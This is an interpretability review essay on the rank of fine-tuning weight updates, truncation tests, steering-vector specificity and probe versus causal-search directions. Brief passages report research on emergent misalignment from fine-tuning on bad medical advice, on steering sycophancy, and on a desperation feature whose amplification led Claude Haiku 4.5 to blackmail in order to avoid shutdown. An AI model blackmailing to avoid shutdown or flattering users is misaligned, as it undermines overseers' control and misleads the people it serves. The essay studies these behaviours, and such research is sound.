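Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026), in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, fine-tuned an image-segmentation model to outline tumours in colon scans. LoRA and full fine-tuning scored almost the same (0.865 and 0.860 on a measure of overlap, up from 0.790). But in the attention matrices that both methods could change, 98% of the energy of LoRA's update was in the part of the model that processes the image, while 95% of the energy of full fine-tuning's update was in the part that draws the outline. Some of this difference may come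 from the learning rates, which full fine-tuning set lower for pretrained encoders where it could. Even so, an explanation of the LoRA model would have been wrong about the fully fine-tuned one, despite their similar scores.

### How many directions an ordinary change uses

Unconstrained weight changes nearly always have full rank in the strict sense, since no singular value is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures, which can disagree wildly. Take a matrix with 1,000 singular values, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1. All of them exceed 1% of the largest, so a simple count gives a rank of 1,000. The stable rank, which divides the total energy by the energy of the largest piece,

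$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1{,}099}{100}$$

gives 11. The participation ratio, $\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4$, falls in between.

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) argued that none of these numbers means much until we know its value for a random matrix of the same shape. For example, a random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its size, even though it has no structure. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions and compared the change in its weights with noise. The last two columns give each measure as a share of the maximum possible rank.

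| Measure | The example above | Fine-tuning change | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 1,000 | 97% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | 986 | 82% | 93% |
| Pieces needed for 90% of the energy | 891 | 54% | 72% |
| Participation ratio | 110 | 38% | 75% |
| Stable rank | 11 | 10% | 44% |

The change that fine-tuning makes to the weights has some structure but is some way from low-rank. It has a few strong directions on top of a long tail, and the tail holds most of the energy. This is why the change looks almost like noise by the first measure and far more concentrated by the last. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in noise. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models.

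A concentrated change also doesn't show that the model learned anything useful. Training on Wikipedia articles or Python code gave nearly the same stable rank as training on instructions, and training on articles with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated change. Altaf also trained the model to prefer one answer over another, then repeated the training with half the preferences swapped at random. The first model preferred the right answer to new questions 65% of the time and the second was at chance, but the stable ranks of their weight changes were nearly the same, at 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. The difference between two released checkpoints that don't share a starting point also looked like a fine-tuning update.

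The effect of the change depends on which directions it uses. Altaf took the change that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into a chat model, kept its singular values and replaced its directions with random ones. Adding this randomised change to the base model cut its accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the real change raised it to 64.5% (with a chat prompt). Because the two changes have the same singular values, any measure of rank gives the same result for both.

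Rounding can also add a tail of small singular values. Most released weights are in a format that keeps only eight significant bits. The reinforcement-learning stage of the open model OLMo 2 left 52% of the weights exactly the same. Only 3% of the change's singular values were larger than rounding alone could produce, so a count of the directions in that change would mostly count rounding errors.

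### Why training might favour few directions

There is a reason to expect low rank in some cases. When a layer computes $y = Wx$, the gradient of the loss for one input position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top$$

where $\delta$ records how the loss changes with the layer's output. This is a rank-one matrix, and the gradient over a data set is a sum of such matrices. If the errors $\delta$ all lie in a few directions, or the inputs $x$ do, then the sum has low rank too.

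In small recurrent networks trained on simple tasks, the change to the weights is close to low-rank. In *The Interplay Between Randomness and Structure During Learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on neuroscience tasks, starting from random connections. Low-rank matrices described the changes well, even though the learning was unconstrained. For a linear network on a simplified task, they proved that the change is low-rank because the task is low-dimensional. The low-rank change works together with the random starting connections, which also speed up learning. The final weights include both, so they are not low-rank, and the learned change is only part of the mechanism.

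A language model learns from thousands of different words in varied contexts, so its errors and inputs needn't lie in a few directions. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) use the rank-one form of each gradient term to explain why a single component seems to dominate in reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning has gradients of the same form and doesn't show that dominance, so something else, such as how varied the error signals are, must account for the difference.

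### Whether the largest pieces hold the behaviour

The most direct test is to truncate the change, adding only its largest pieces to the original weights.

Sun and Troitskii (2026) did this in *Shortcuts in the Tail* for three models of up to 7 billion parameters, fully fine-tuned on four classification tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The changes were not low-rank, since capturing 90% of the energy took 73–78% of the pieces. That is close to Altaf's average for noise in the smallest of these models, although the two figures cover different matrices. Yet keeping only the largest 5–20% of pieces lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and task. Keeping random pieces lowered it more, and keeping the smallest pieces lowered it most. For these tasks, the largest pieces hold most of what the models need to be accurate, although one would not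 have guessed this from the spectrum.

Truncation also made the models rely less on shortcuts, such as treating any mention of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. The gap in accuracy between groups where the shortcut gives the right answer and groups where it doesn't fell by 23–68%. Sun and Troitskii propose that training stores the task in the large pieces and the shortcut in the tail. A simpler explanation also fits their data: truncation makes the whole change smaller, which moves the model partway back to its original state. They didn't include a control that shrank the whole update evenly. In Altaf's experiments, shrinking an entire update to about three quarters of its size improved accuracy on the maths problems by 3.4 points, more than either of two edits that shrank only the tail.

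Another of their controls is evidence that large pieces don't always hold the behaviour. They added a marker to every negative film review in a training set, so the model learned to call any review with the marker negative. On a test set where the marker was unrelated to sentiment, the model's accuracy was 51%, compared with 88% for the original model. Keeping only the largest 5% of pieces brought accuracy back to 87%, so those pieces contained almost none of the simple rule the model had learned. Keeping the largest 20% preserved about three quarters of the effect in the smallest model.

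Drake and Eberstadt truncated the weight change from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The more pieces of the change they kept, the more often the model gave misaligned answers. With 256 pieces, a twentieth of the model's 5,120 dimensions, the rate came close to that of the fully fine-tuned model. So although a single rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned, full fine-tuning on the same kind of data can spread the behaviour over dozens or hundreds of pieces.

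The boldest claim for the largest piece concerns reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct answers to practice problems. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the largest piece of each matrix's change recovers over 99% of the gains in reasoning. They found that recovering the gains from supervised fine-tuning or distillation took many more pieces.

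The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is a ratio of accuracies and ignores the model's accuracy before training. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80% and the rank-one version scored 79%, the ratio would be 98.8%, but the rank-one version would have recovered 90% of the gain. If it scored 70%, it would have recovered none of the gain, and the ratio would still be 87.5%.

The more serious problem is that Cai and colleagues scaled up the top piece until it was as large as the whole change. If a piece holds a share $p$ of the energy, this multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{p}$, or five times for a share of 4%. Ye and colleagues, who use the same procedure, say that the piece is too small to have an effect without this scaling. The experiment is therefore closer to steering than to ablation. It shows that the direction of the top piece can produce the reasoning gains when amplified,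 but not that the piece produced them at its original size.

Ye and colleagues then tested how the amplified top piece affects abilities outside mathematics. In a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, using it in place of the full change lowered scores from 74.3% to 71.2% on general knowledge, from 77.4% to 73.2% on safety and from 78.2% to 74.6% on following instructions. Most of the other models trained purely by reinforcement learning also got worse. They conclude that the smaller pieces preserve these abilities. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point, scored 74.6%, 78.3% and 78.7% with none of the pieces, so the smaller pieces can't be what stores these abilities. It seems more likely that the amplified top piece damages them, and that the smaller pieces either compensate for the damage or were harmless.

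This leaves open whether the tail is only noise. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models a fine-tuning change as a low-rank signal plus random noise, and removes the noise to repair lost abilities. Altaf's experiments partly support this, since deleting the smallest 1% of an update's energy made no measurable difference. But deleting 59% of the energy lowered the score on the maths problems by 4.2 points, and the marker experiment shows that a behaviour can depend on pieces well outside the top few.

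### Modular arithmetic

Truncation fails most clearly in small networks that learn an exact algorithm. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Yongzhong Xu (2025) trained transformers with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters to compute $x + y$, $xy$ and $x^2 + y^2$ modulo 97 simultaneously. Each network trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. Xu tested three network sizes, each with five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. In all fifteen conditions, the network eventually answered nearly every unseen pair correctly.

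Xu then truncated the change in every matrix of the shared layers, and left the embeddings and output layers as training had set them. At rank 50, the truncated changes kept about 88% of their energy, but accuracy was around 1%, which is chance. At rank 64, it depended heavily on the condition, from 3% to 87%:

| Network | Weight decay | Rank 64 in every matrix | Five directions of the training path | Untruncated |
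|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| Small | 1.0 | 4% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 3% | 99% | 99% |
| Large | 0.1 | 74% | 97% | 99% |
| Large | 1.0 | 8% | 99% | 99% |

The small and medium networks are 128 dimensions wide, so rank 64 is half the maximum. Most conditions needed 80 to 100 pieces before accuracy began to recover. Xu concludes that the algorithm is spread over the full rank of every matrix, and that strong weight decay pushes the algorithm further into the tail.

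Another possible explanation, which Xu doesn't test, is that truncation brings back noise from the random starting weights. Weight decay erases those weights over time. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the old weights by 0.9999, so less than a millionth of the starting weights remains after the 157,000 steps that the small network needed. The change $W_1 - W_0$ therefore contains the whole of $-W_0$, a full-rank random matrix, whatever the network has learned. Truncating the change stops it from fully cancelling $W_0$, and the noise left over can wreck a model, as Altaf found. If stronger decay leaves the learned weights smaller relative to this noise, it should make the damage worse, which matches the table. Truncating $W_1$ itself would show whether the learned weights are full-rank.

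Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it starts from useful weights and changes them only a little. The problem would also explain why these networks look so different from the recurrent networks that Schuessler and colleagues trained, where a low-rank change left the random starting weights mostly in place.

Even if the learned weights have full rank, the mechanism could still have a simple description. Such networks often arrange numbers in two-dimensional circles, which is compatible with a full-rank change to the weights.

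### Five directions of the training path

Xu also found that the learned solution looks low-dimensional when measured another way. Xu saved each network's parameters throughout training, treated each saved copy as one long list of changes from the starting values, and found the main directions of the resulting path. The first direction accounted for 90–97% of the variance along the path, and the first three accounted for more than 96%. Projecting the final change onto the top five directions restored 93–99% accuracy.

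This is consistent with the failure of truncation, because each direction of the path changes every matrix at once and can be full-rank in all of them. A small intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low rank for the same reason. The directions don't compress the weights either. Each one has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing five takes more numbers than storing the final weights.

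The result is also partly circular. Late checkpoints have the most influence on the first direction because they are far from the starting weights. They are also close to the final weights, so the first direction will point roughly from the starting weights toward the final ones. A single direction could restore 100% of the accuracy if we chose the total change in the weights as that direction.

Random walks show how little it takes for a path to look low-dimensional. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in 2018 that PCA finds a few dominant components even in a walk that takes every step in a random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, measured from its starting point as Xu measured training, component $k$ holds a share of

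$$\frac{8}{\pi^2 (2k-1)^2}$$

This gives 81% for the first component, 93% for the first three and 96% for the first five. The same formula gives the share of the final displacement's squared length that each component recovers. Xu does not report this baseline. Xu's networks followed somewhat straighter paths than this, but a path with no structure would also have most of their apparent simplicity.

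The methods being compared also keep different shares of the change. Five directions would recover 96% of the energy even on a random walk, whereas rank 64 keeps about 90% in the smaller networks. Truncation reaches 99% at a rank of about 100, which is around where accuracy returns. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the methods, but energy alone can't explain why conditions with nearly identical spectra differ so much at rank 64.

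The circularity would go away if the directions came only from checkpoints saved before the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly. If five directions from those checkpoints still contained the solution, that would be evidence about how the network learns. The current result shows that the network took a fairly direct path to its final weights during training, but not how the trained network computes its answers.

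## Whether steering a behaviour shows how the model produces it

If steering along a direction makes a behaviour more common, the direction can cause that behaviour. This does not show whether the model normally uses the direction, or whether other directions would have worked just as well.

Suppose a later layer computes $y = h_1 + h_2$, and the model flatters the user when $y$ is large. On real inputs, $h_1$ varies while $h_2$ is always close to zero. Adding 1 to $h_2$ raises $y$ by exactly as much as adding 1 to $h_1$, so $h_2$ steers flattery just as well, even though $h_1$ determines whether the model flatters on real inputs. Most combinations of changes to $h_1$ and $h_2$ would also steer flattery.

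### Making a direction from contrasting examples

A common method, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two possible answers. For sycophancy, one answer agrees with an opinion the user has stated and the other doesn't. Researchers run the model on each question once with each answer, record the activations $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ at the answer, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

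Because both runs contain the same question, much of what they share cancels, and the peculiarities of single questions tend to average out. The remaining differences are those that consistently separate the two sets of answers, and they can include more than the intended concept. If the sycophantic answers also tended to be more polite, $v$ would partly be a direction for politeness.

The average is a good summary only if the individual differences point in roughly the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that this agreement correlates with every measure of steering success in the study. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering also works better when the two sets of activations are well separated, but does not establish whether the model uses that separation.

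### Controls for specificity

A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a steering experiment needs controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the best evidence that contrastive directions are specific. Raj steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one set of questions to build the directions, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third to measure the effect. Across 109 interventions, steering moved the probability of the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). Raj compared each intervention with 60 control directions, 20 of each of three kinds.

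| Control | What it keeps from the real intervention | Mean gain | Real direction beats nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | Size of the push | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | Examples and averaging method | 0.001 | 73% |
| Random direction, same disruption | Effect on predictions for unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

The figures for the two random controls are calculated from results for the individual models. To shuffle the labels, Raj swapped the positive and negative answers in each pair with probability one half. To match disruption, Raj adjusted the strength of a random direction until it changed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The last column gives the share of interventions in which the real direction did better than the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

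The near-zero means are weak evidence of specificity, because in each of these control families a direction is as likely to appear as its opposite. If pushing along a direction and pushing against it have roughly opposite effects, the mean will be near zero however strong the individual controls are. The last column doesn't have this problem. It supports specificity clearly for the random controls and less clearly for the shuffled ones.

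*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains why shuffled controls are hard to beat. The study compared a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 directions of each control type, all matched for disruption. The real direction shifted the model's preference between the two answers by an average of 4.23 logits. The random directions were nearly perpendicular to it, yet one in twenty shifted the preference by at least 2.35 logits, more than half as much. No random direction had a larger effect than the real one, but four shuffled directions did. All four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the real direction, so they were nearly copies of it.

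Such near-copies are common. About a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. In the extreme case where every pair of answers gives the same difference $d$, shuffling the signs can only produce a multiple of $d$, which after rescaling is either the original direction or its opposite. More generally, if $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the real direction, the spread of the cosines is approximately

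$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i\,\|d_i\|}$$

where rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't help. Pairs that agree well tend to give good steering vectors, but they also make the shuffled control weak. The 73% in Raj's comparison is therefore not much of a mark against the real directions.

The average effect can also hide failures. Luo and colleagues' steering moved the answer at least 1.5 logits in the wrong direction on about one in twenty questions.

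Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but that this doesn't make a direction "a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior". The study's tests with open-ended answers, which a judge model scored from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, support this caution. Sycophancy rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering hallucination in either direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some of these directions may therefore control the choice between two listed answers more than the behaviour they are named after. Steering also reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 10 percentage points on average.

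### Whether the model makes the same change itself

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering recreates an activation that the model produces on its own. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, which obscured the task. They then steered the model on the shuffled prompt with a function vector. This vector is built from the attention heads that best restore the task, using their average outputs on prompts with correct answers.

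If the function vector recreates the model's own state, then copying the final position's activation at the same layer from the correct run should also work, and so should adding the function vector scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two runs. Neither intervention had much effect.

| Intervention on the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
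| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The percentages are shares of the gain from copying the natural activations at that layer and all later ones. Copying them gave the correct answer on all 64 prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

At the layers tested, then, the steering vector that worked was unlike anything the model produces there itself. This doesn't show that the model never uses the vector. Shih and colleagues steered at blocks 7 and 8, where the final position may not yet have received information about the task from the examples. If so, there was little there for the vector to resemble, and the model could still use something similar at a later layer or another position.

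The function vector's effect was also less specific in Qwen than in Llama. In Llama, other directions of the same length had effects between −32% and 9%. In Qwen, three of the four alternatives had larger effects than the function vector, at 61% to 67%, and one of those was the function vector for a different task. The fourth, a random direction, reached 18%. Comparing the Qwen vector only with a random direction would have made it look much more specific than it is.

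*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues more generally that steering is unnatural, by proving that steered activations almost surely differ from those of every real prompt. But an exact match is a very strict test, because prompts are discrete and activations are continuous. Even a tiny random nudge would be expected to miss every natural activation. How far steered activations are from natural ones matters more. The proof doesn't bound that distance, but Shih and colleagues measured it.

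They also constructed a case in which an edit does change the information the model computes from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the current state's position to represent the opposite bit, without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after edits of the same rank in random subspaces.

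More importantly, when the researchers changed the next move, the next state changed accordingly. A vector that only favoured one answer would not produce this pattern. The edit used 16 directions, but one was enough in the first version of the task and two in the second. A very low-rank description can therefore identify a variable that the model computes with. However, a model trained only on the final answers did not use the edited bit, even though a probe could decode it perfectly at that position.

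In the first version of the task, steering the trained model with a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's energy lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that held the bit. Later layers might convert one change into the other, but the similar success rates are not evidence that they do.

Joshi and colleagues list the further evidence needed to treat a steering vector as one of the model's own variables. The vector should keep working on new kinds of input, be confined to a limited subspace, and ideally combine in the right way with the model's other computations. The edited bit meets the last condition, because the next move acts on it as it would on a real state. Researchers can also look for a variable directly, using interchange interventions along learned subspaces.

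### How many directions control a behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If later layers ignore a direction $v_0$, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

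$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as well as $v$. The algebra is right, but it holds only for small pushes. $J$ also changes with the input, so $v_0$ has to be a direction that later layers ignore on every input.

Their experiments don't establish that many such directions exist. They estimated the number from how little the activations vary, which is a poor guide to what later layers use. They also added random perpendicular vectors of length one and found little change in classifier scores for traits such as formality. But they didn't scale the steering vector to length one, so the additions may have been too small to matter. In a separate test, they added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured the output scores directly. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, the perpendicular vector moved the scores by 41 units, compared with 44 for the steering vector,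 so the added direction clearly affected the model's output.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, provide better evidence that several directions can do the same job. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions beyond which more add no control. If $S(k)$ is the success rate with $k$ directions, the dimensionality is the number $t$ for which

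$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

Success requires the text to stay coherent, and the definition covers both inducing the behaviour and suppressing it.

In two small models, one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions did not capture refusal in ordinary contexts, such as declining a harmless request because of an instruction to refuse everything. Directions for safety refusals also gave little control over these ordinary refusals. So two refusals can read almost the same and still depend on different internal states.

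Steering dimensionality counts how many directions are needed together, so several different directions may each control a behaviour whose steering dimensionality is one. In the example at the start of this section, flattery has a steering dimensionality of one, and $h_1$, $h_2$ and most mixtures of them each control it because they all feed the same sum. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points to something similar in real models, where different steering methods act through a shared circuit in later layers.

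The failure with five directions is also hard to interpret. The behaviour might need more than five, or fixed directions might not control it at all. The three standard methods used to find the directions may have missed better ones. In one of the two models, the larger interventions also made the text less coherent.

### What reads the direction

If a later component reads the activation along $w$, adding a steering vector $v$ scaled by $\alpha$ changes the value it reads by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. The vector's effect therefore depends on which components read it and what they do with the result, and the examples used to build the vector contain no information about either.

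*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines how steering depends on the model's output matrix, one of the components that read the activations. Across 24 families of concepts, steering was more effective when the concept could be read linearly after applying this matrix to the activation. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering along their mean difference did nothing. This is only a tendency, since steering also worked in the ten task–model pairs described earlier where the answer couldn't be read through the output matrix.

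Adding a direction that detects a behaviour can even reduce that behaviour. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied directions in the outputs of single attention heads. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction separated wealth-seeking answers from others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the more of it they added, the less wealth-seeking the model became. They found such inverted directions in all three models they tested and for all five concepts.

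Even before the model had written a word, adding a normal direction shifted later heads as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted one shifted them as if it were absent. The heads' responses separated 45 inverted directions from 45 normal ones with a score of 0.91. Torop and colleagues chose the strongest cases they could find, so these numbers don't show how common inversion is. But when they used the responses to decide which directions to reverse in an established steering method, results improved in 27 of 30 comparisons.

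Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) applied the same idea to features that look alike. Their paper, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model that stands in for the network's MLP layers. When they asked a model "What is the color of grass?", two of the active features seemed to mean "green". Both were active on similar texts, sat in similar middle layers, and directly raised the probability of similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

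The feature that changed the answer was connected to later features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to later features for writing hexadecimal colour codes, such as the digits in "#6dbe5b", which suggested that it should matter when the model has to write such a code. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

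Describing features only by when they are active would have given both the same label. That label would have been wrong about what one of them does when the model answers the question about grass, though it would have accurately described when both are active.

To see whether this generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which inhibiting only one had an effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. The score was the normalised rank of the right feature,

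$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guesses. With only the texts on which each feature was most active, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.446, while adding its downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information it was 0.355.

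In a group of four, going from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature up by about a third of a place. The gain is small and comes from only ten groups, though a better judge might have used the same information better. But the connections helped much more than the promoted words did, which fits the view that a feature's role depends on which parts of the model read it.

The distinction can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that led the model to blackmail when amplified. This is evidence that the feature can cause blackmail, but it doesn't establish that the feature would be responsible if the model blackmailed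 someone without being steered. The connections are also between features of the transcoder, so they describe the model only to the extent that the transcoder computes in the same way.

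## Whether a search for causal directions finds the model's own variables

In steering experiments, researchers start with a direction and see what it changes. They can also start with a variable that the model might compute, such as a person's birth year, and search for the direction that represents it. Some searches look for the direction that best predicts the variable. Others look for a direction along which swapping values between inputs changes the output as swapping the variable itself would. The two kinds of search often find different directions, and neither is guaranteed to find one that the model uses.

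### Searching by prediction and by intervention

A linear probe predicts a quantity $f$ from an activation by a weighted sum, $\hat f = w \cdot h$, once we have subtracted the averages of both. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. Statisticians usually raise $\lambda$ to improve predictions on new data. The probe's direction is $w$ divided by its length, and it doesn't depend on the later layers.

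Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, does involve the later layers. The researcher first writes a small algorithm that the model might follow, such as "recall the year of birth, then give its decade", and chooses one of the algorithm's intermediate variables. The search then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a base input and a source input, and record the activations $h$ and $h'$.
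2. Rotate both activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
3. Let the model finish its run from the patched activation.
4. Compare its output with the algorithm's output when the variable takes the source's value.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer, leaving the model's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the second step in much the same way. If $R$ is the rotation and $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the patched activation is

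$$\tilde h = R^\top\left[(I - D)\,R h + D\,R h'\right]$$

For $k = 1$, this is an ordinary interchange intervention along a direction learned by gradient descent. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### Why plain probes favour quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared these searches on Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", for people born between 1900 and 1999, and took the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. The next digit gives the decade, so they summarised the model's answer as the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. To test a direction, they copied the value along it from one person's run (the source) into another's. The error after intervention is the squared difference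 between the model's new answer and the source person's true decade.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The birth years are scaled to have a variance of 1, so the plain probe, which predicts best, leaves only 7% of the variance unexplained. But intervening on its direction has no visible effect on the output, since the error is 13.7 with or without the intervention. Intervening on the direction that predicts worst changes the output most.

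A short derivation shows how this can happen. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the probe's error splits into a separate problem for each component. Let $z_j$ be the value of activation $j$ along one component. The weight $w$ on that component minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero, then dividing through by $n$, gives

$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(z, f)}{\text{Var}(z) + \lambda/n}$$

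For the plain probe, the weight is just the covariance divided by the variance. A component that has nothing to do with birth years will still covary with them slightly in any finite sample, typically by about $\sigma_z \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_z^2$ leaves a weight of about

$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z \sqrt{n}}$$

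which grows without limit as the component gets quieter. Here is an invented example with $n = 8{,}000$ and $\sigma_f = 1$. One component carries real information about birth years (a correlation of 0.5), and the other carries none.

| | Informative component | Quiet, unrelated component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with birth year | 1.5 | 0.00011 |
| Weight in a plain probe | 0.17 | 1.1 |
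| Weight with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.15 | 0.00009 |

The quiet component barely changes the plain probe's predictions, because its weight multiplies values around 0.01. But that weight accounts for most of the length of $w$, so the probe points almost entirely along a component unrelated to birth years. The ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator from falling below $\lambda/n$.

In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Components that have no effect individually could still have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest weights in the plain probe. DAS found no direction within those components that had an effect.

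As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge regression weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a component unrelated to the target gets almost no weight even if its variance is large. The largest component in this layer had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, but it had little weight in that direction. Here, high variance was associated with use by the model only among directions that also tracked birth years.

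Testing the probes on new people would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the plain probe's error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on held-out data while the ridge probe's barely changed. It wouldn't have helped in the other test, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The plain probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences there, yet steering with it still had almost no effect. Good prediction on new data is therefore not enough to show that the model uses a probe's direction, even when data is plentiful.

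The agreement between ridge and DAS is encouraging, since an angle of 26° is very small for two directions in 4,096 dimensions. But it is not fully independent evidence, because Emneby and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using the error after intervention. The DAS direction also doesn't fully account for how the model represents birth years, since an error of 6.4 still means a typical miss of two and a half decades. Part of that miss may come from the model's own errors about birth years, because the result is compared with the true decade, not the decade the model would have given for the source.

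### How a patch can create a variable

An intervention can produce the right output through a direction that the model doesn't use, so these results are not enough reason to trust the search by intervention.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, and the output equals its value, so the output is always 0. We then patch from an input with activation $(1, 0)$ into one with $(-1, 0)$.

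| What we copy | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The unread coordinate | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The read coordinate | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The value along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| The whole activation | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |

The values along the diagonal are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Copying the first over the second adds $\sqrt{2}$ times the unit vector along the diagonal, which equals $(1, 1)$. The inputs differ only in the coordinate that the output doesn't read, and the patch adds half of that difference to the coordinate it does read. DAS searches for directions that affect the output when patched, so it would pick the diagonal.

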